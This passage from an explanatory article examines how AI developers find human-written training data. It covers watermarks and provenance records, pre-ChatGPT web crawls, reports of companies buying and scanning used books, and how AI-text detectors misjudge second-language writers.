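A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a generator adds as it writes, for example by slightly favouring certain words, so that software can recognise the text later. Dolezal and colleagues warn that people can easily get around text watermarks, and that laws relying on them or on detectors may be inadequate. Watermarks also help only if whoever runs the model adds them. Anyone running an open model can leave them out, and text already online has none.

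Dolezal and colleagues suggest moving towards cryptographic records that verify human origin, similar to the C2PA standard, which attaches signed information about a file's source and editing history. These records would let developers select text with a known origin instead of guessing which pages are synthetic. However, the record is lost when someone copies the words into a new page, and a signature proves only who vouched for a text, which may not be who wrote it. Most human writing online would lack a record at first, so developers who required one would exclude nearly all of it. Dolezal and colleagues did not test this proposal.

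### Archives from before ChatGPT

Old crawls are the most reliable large-scale source of human text. In crawls made between 2019 and 2021, a good detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages as AI-written. Anyone can download these crawls, and they can also serve as a sample of normal human writing for screening methods that compare new text with it.

Old crawls can anchor a training set, but they cannot supply fresh real data about later events, new software or recent changes in language.

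Licensed text is more current, but a licence does not guarantee that a person wrote it. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that detected AI use in about 9 percent of 186,000 articles published by American newspapers in summer 2025. A developer who buys recent journalism may need to check it as carefully as web pages.

### Who is buying used books?

In July 2026, several outlets reported that AI companies were buying used books in bulk because old books contain no AI text. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up old books"), for example, credits the news site 404 Media and names ISBNdb, a book database company, as the middleman.

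404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books*, published on 21 July, quotes a sales page on which ISBNdb offered to find printed books for AI developers. Nine days later, 404 Media reported that the company said it "has never purchased, scanned, or sold a book" and called the page a test of market interest. The page therefore shows that one company thought there might be demand, but not that it supplied any books.

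The July report also relied on an anonymous bookseller. According to the bookseller's account in Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are reportedly shredding millions of books to train models*, sales rose from about 20 books in a good week to several hundred. The article calls this a fivefold increase, though the figures imply at least tenfold, and acknowledges that there is no concrete proof of who was buying.

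There is stronger evidence that AI companies do buy and scan books. The *Order on Fair Use* issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in June 2025 states that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought printed books, tore off their bindings and scanned them. Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case* reports that Anthropic spent millions on the books and discarded them afterwards.

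404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* later identified a second buyer, Amazon. Reporters hid a tracking device in an order and followed it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where workers cut up and scan books. Amazon told City AM that it buys books to develop its products and services (*Amazon says it buys books in bulk to 'improve products'*), but the quoted statement does not mention AI training.

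This first-hand evidence does not establish that the buyers chose books because they predate AI text. In 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*, an employee describes sealed new books, library discards, British government papers and pallets of Japanese titles. That range suggests Amazon wanted any text it did not yet have.

A request to a Dutch bookseller fits the theory better. Sataua (2026) reports in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was spam* that a company called 2077AI asked for 3,001 titles, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021. Those dates would suit a buyer looking for the most recent text from before ChatGPT. But the company did not mention AI in its email or answer questions about its purpose.

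A million books of roughly 100,000 tokens each would add only 100 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the 15 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3. But local histories and specialist monographs contain rare facts that may be missing from the web, and a small amount of such text could do more to preserve the tail of the data distribution than a much larger number of ordinary pages.

### Who gains if clean text becomes scarce

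Shumailov and colleagues predicted an advantage for developers who collected their data early. Public archives limit that advantage for web text, since a new company or a university can still download old crawls. The advantage is larger for text that the archives lack, such as books, private collections and pages behind logins.

The 2025 court order makes this advantage easier to buy. The judge ruled that digitizing purchased print books was fair use, which gives American developers with enough money a legal precedent for doing it. Publishers Weekly also quotes the court's finding that Anthropic kept its digital copies as a permanent library, including books it had decided not to use for training. Competitors can't borrow from that library, so they have to buy and scan other copies. This is expensive but possible for a common textbook, whereas destroying one of the few surviving copies of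 a book may leave later buyers unable to get the text. An Anthropic spokesperson told Sataua that the company does not acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books.

Publishers and libraries with well-dated collections would also gain, because they could charge more for access. Developers working in smaller languages would be worse off, because they have fewer old pages to use and weaker tools for cleaning new ones. More than half of the non-English pages that Visokay and colleagues sampled are in languages that none of their test sets cover, so the detectors' accuracy on those pages is unknown.

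### Writers whom detectors misjudge

Some detectors, including Binoculars, treat predictable text as a sign of AI. People writing in a second language may use a smaller vocabulary and more standard phrases, which could make their work look machine-written. The closest evidence from web crawls is that Open Pangram had a false-positive rate of 28.5 percent on bilingual pages and 4.5 percent on English-only pages, though this comparison did not test non-native writers. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives cluster within particular sites, so the detector may be reacting to page templates rather than the prose.

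If a group that wrote 1 percent of the human pages did face these rates, one pass of filtering would leave it with about 0.75 percent. Models trained on the filtered text would then produce less writing like the group's, and a detector calibrated on that narrower sample might score the group's work as even more unusual.

Even an accurate detector could have this effect. Dolezal and colleagues note that AI can help non-native speakers join online discussions more fluently. Someone might write about a local event from direct experience and use a chatbot only to correct the English. The detector would correctly flag the page as AI-edited, but deleting it would remove new information that no model had produced. Down-weighting the page would keep some of that information, and a developer could limit the harm further by measuring false alarms separately for second-language writers before choosing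 a cut-off.
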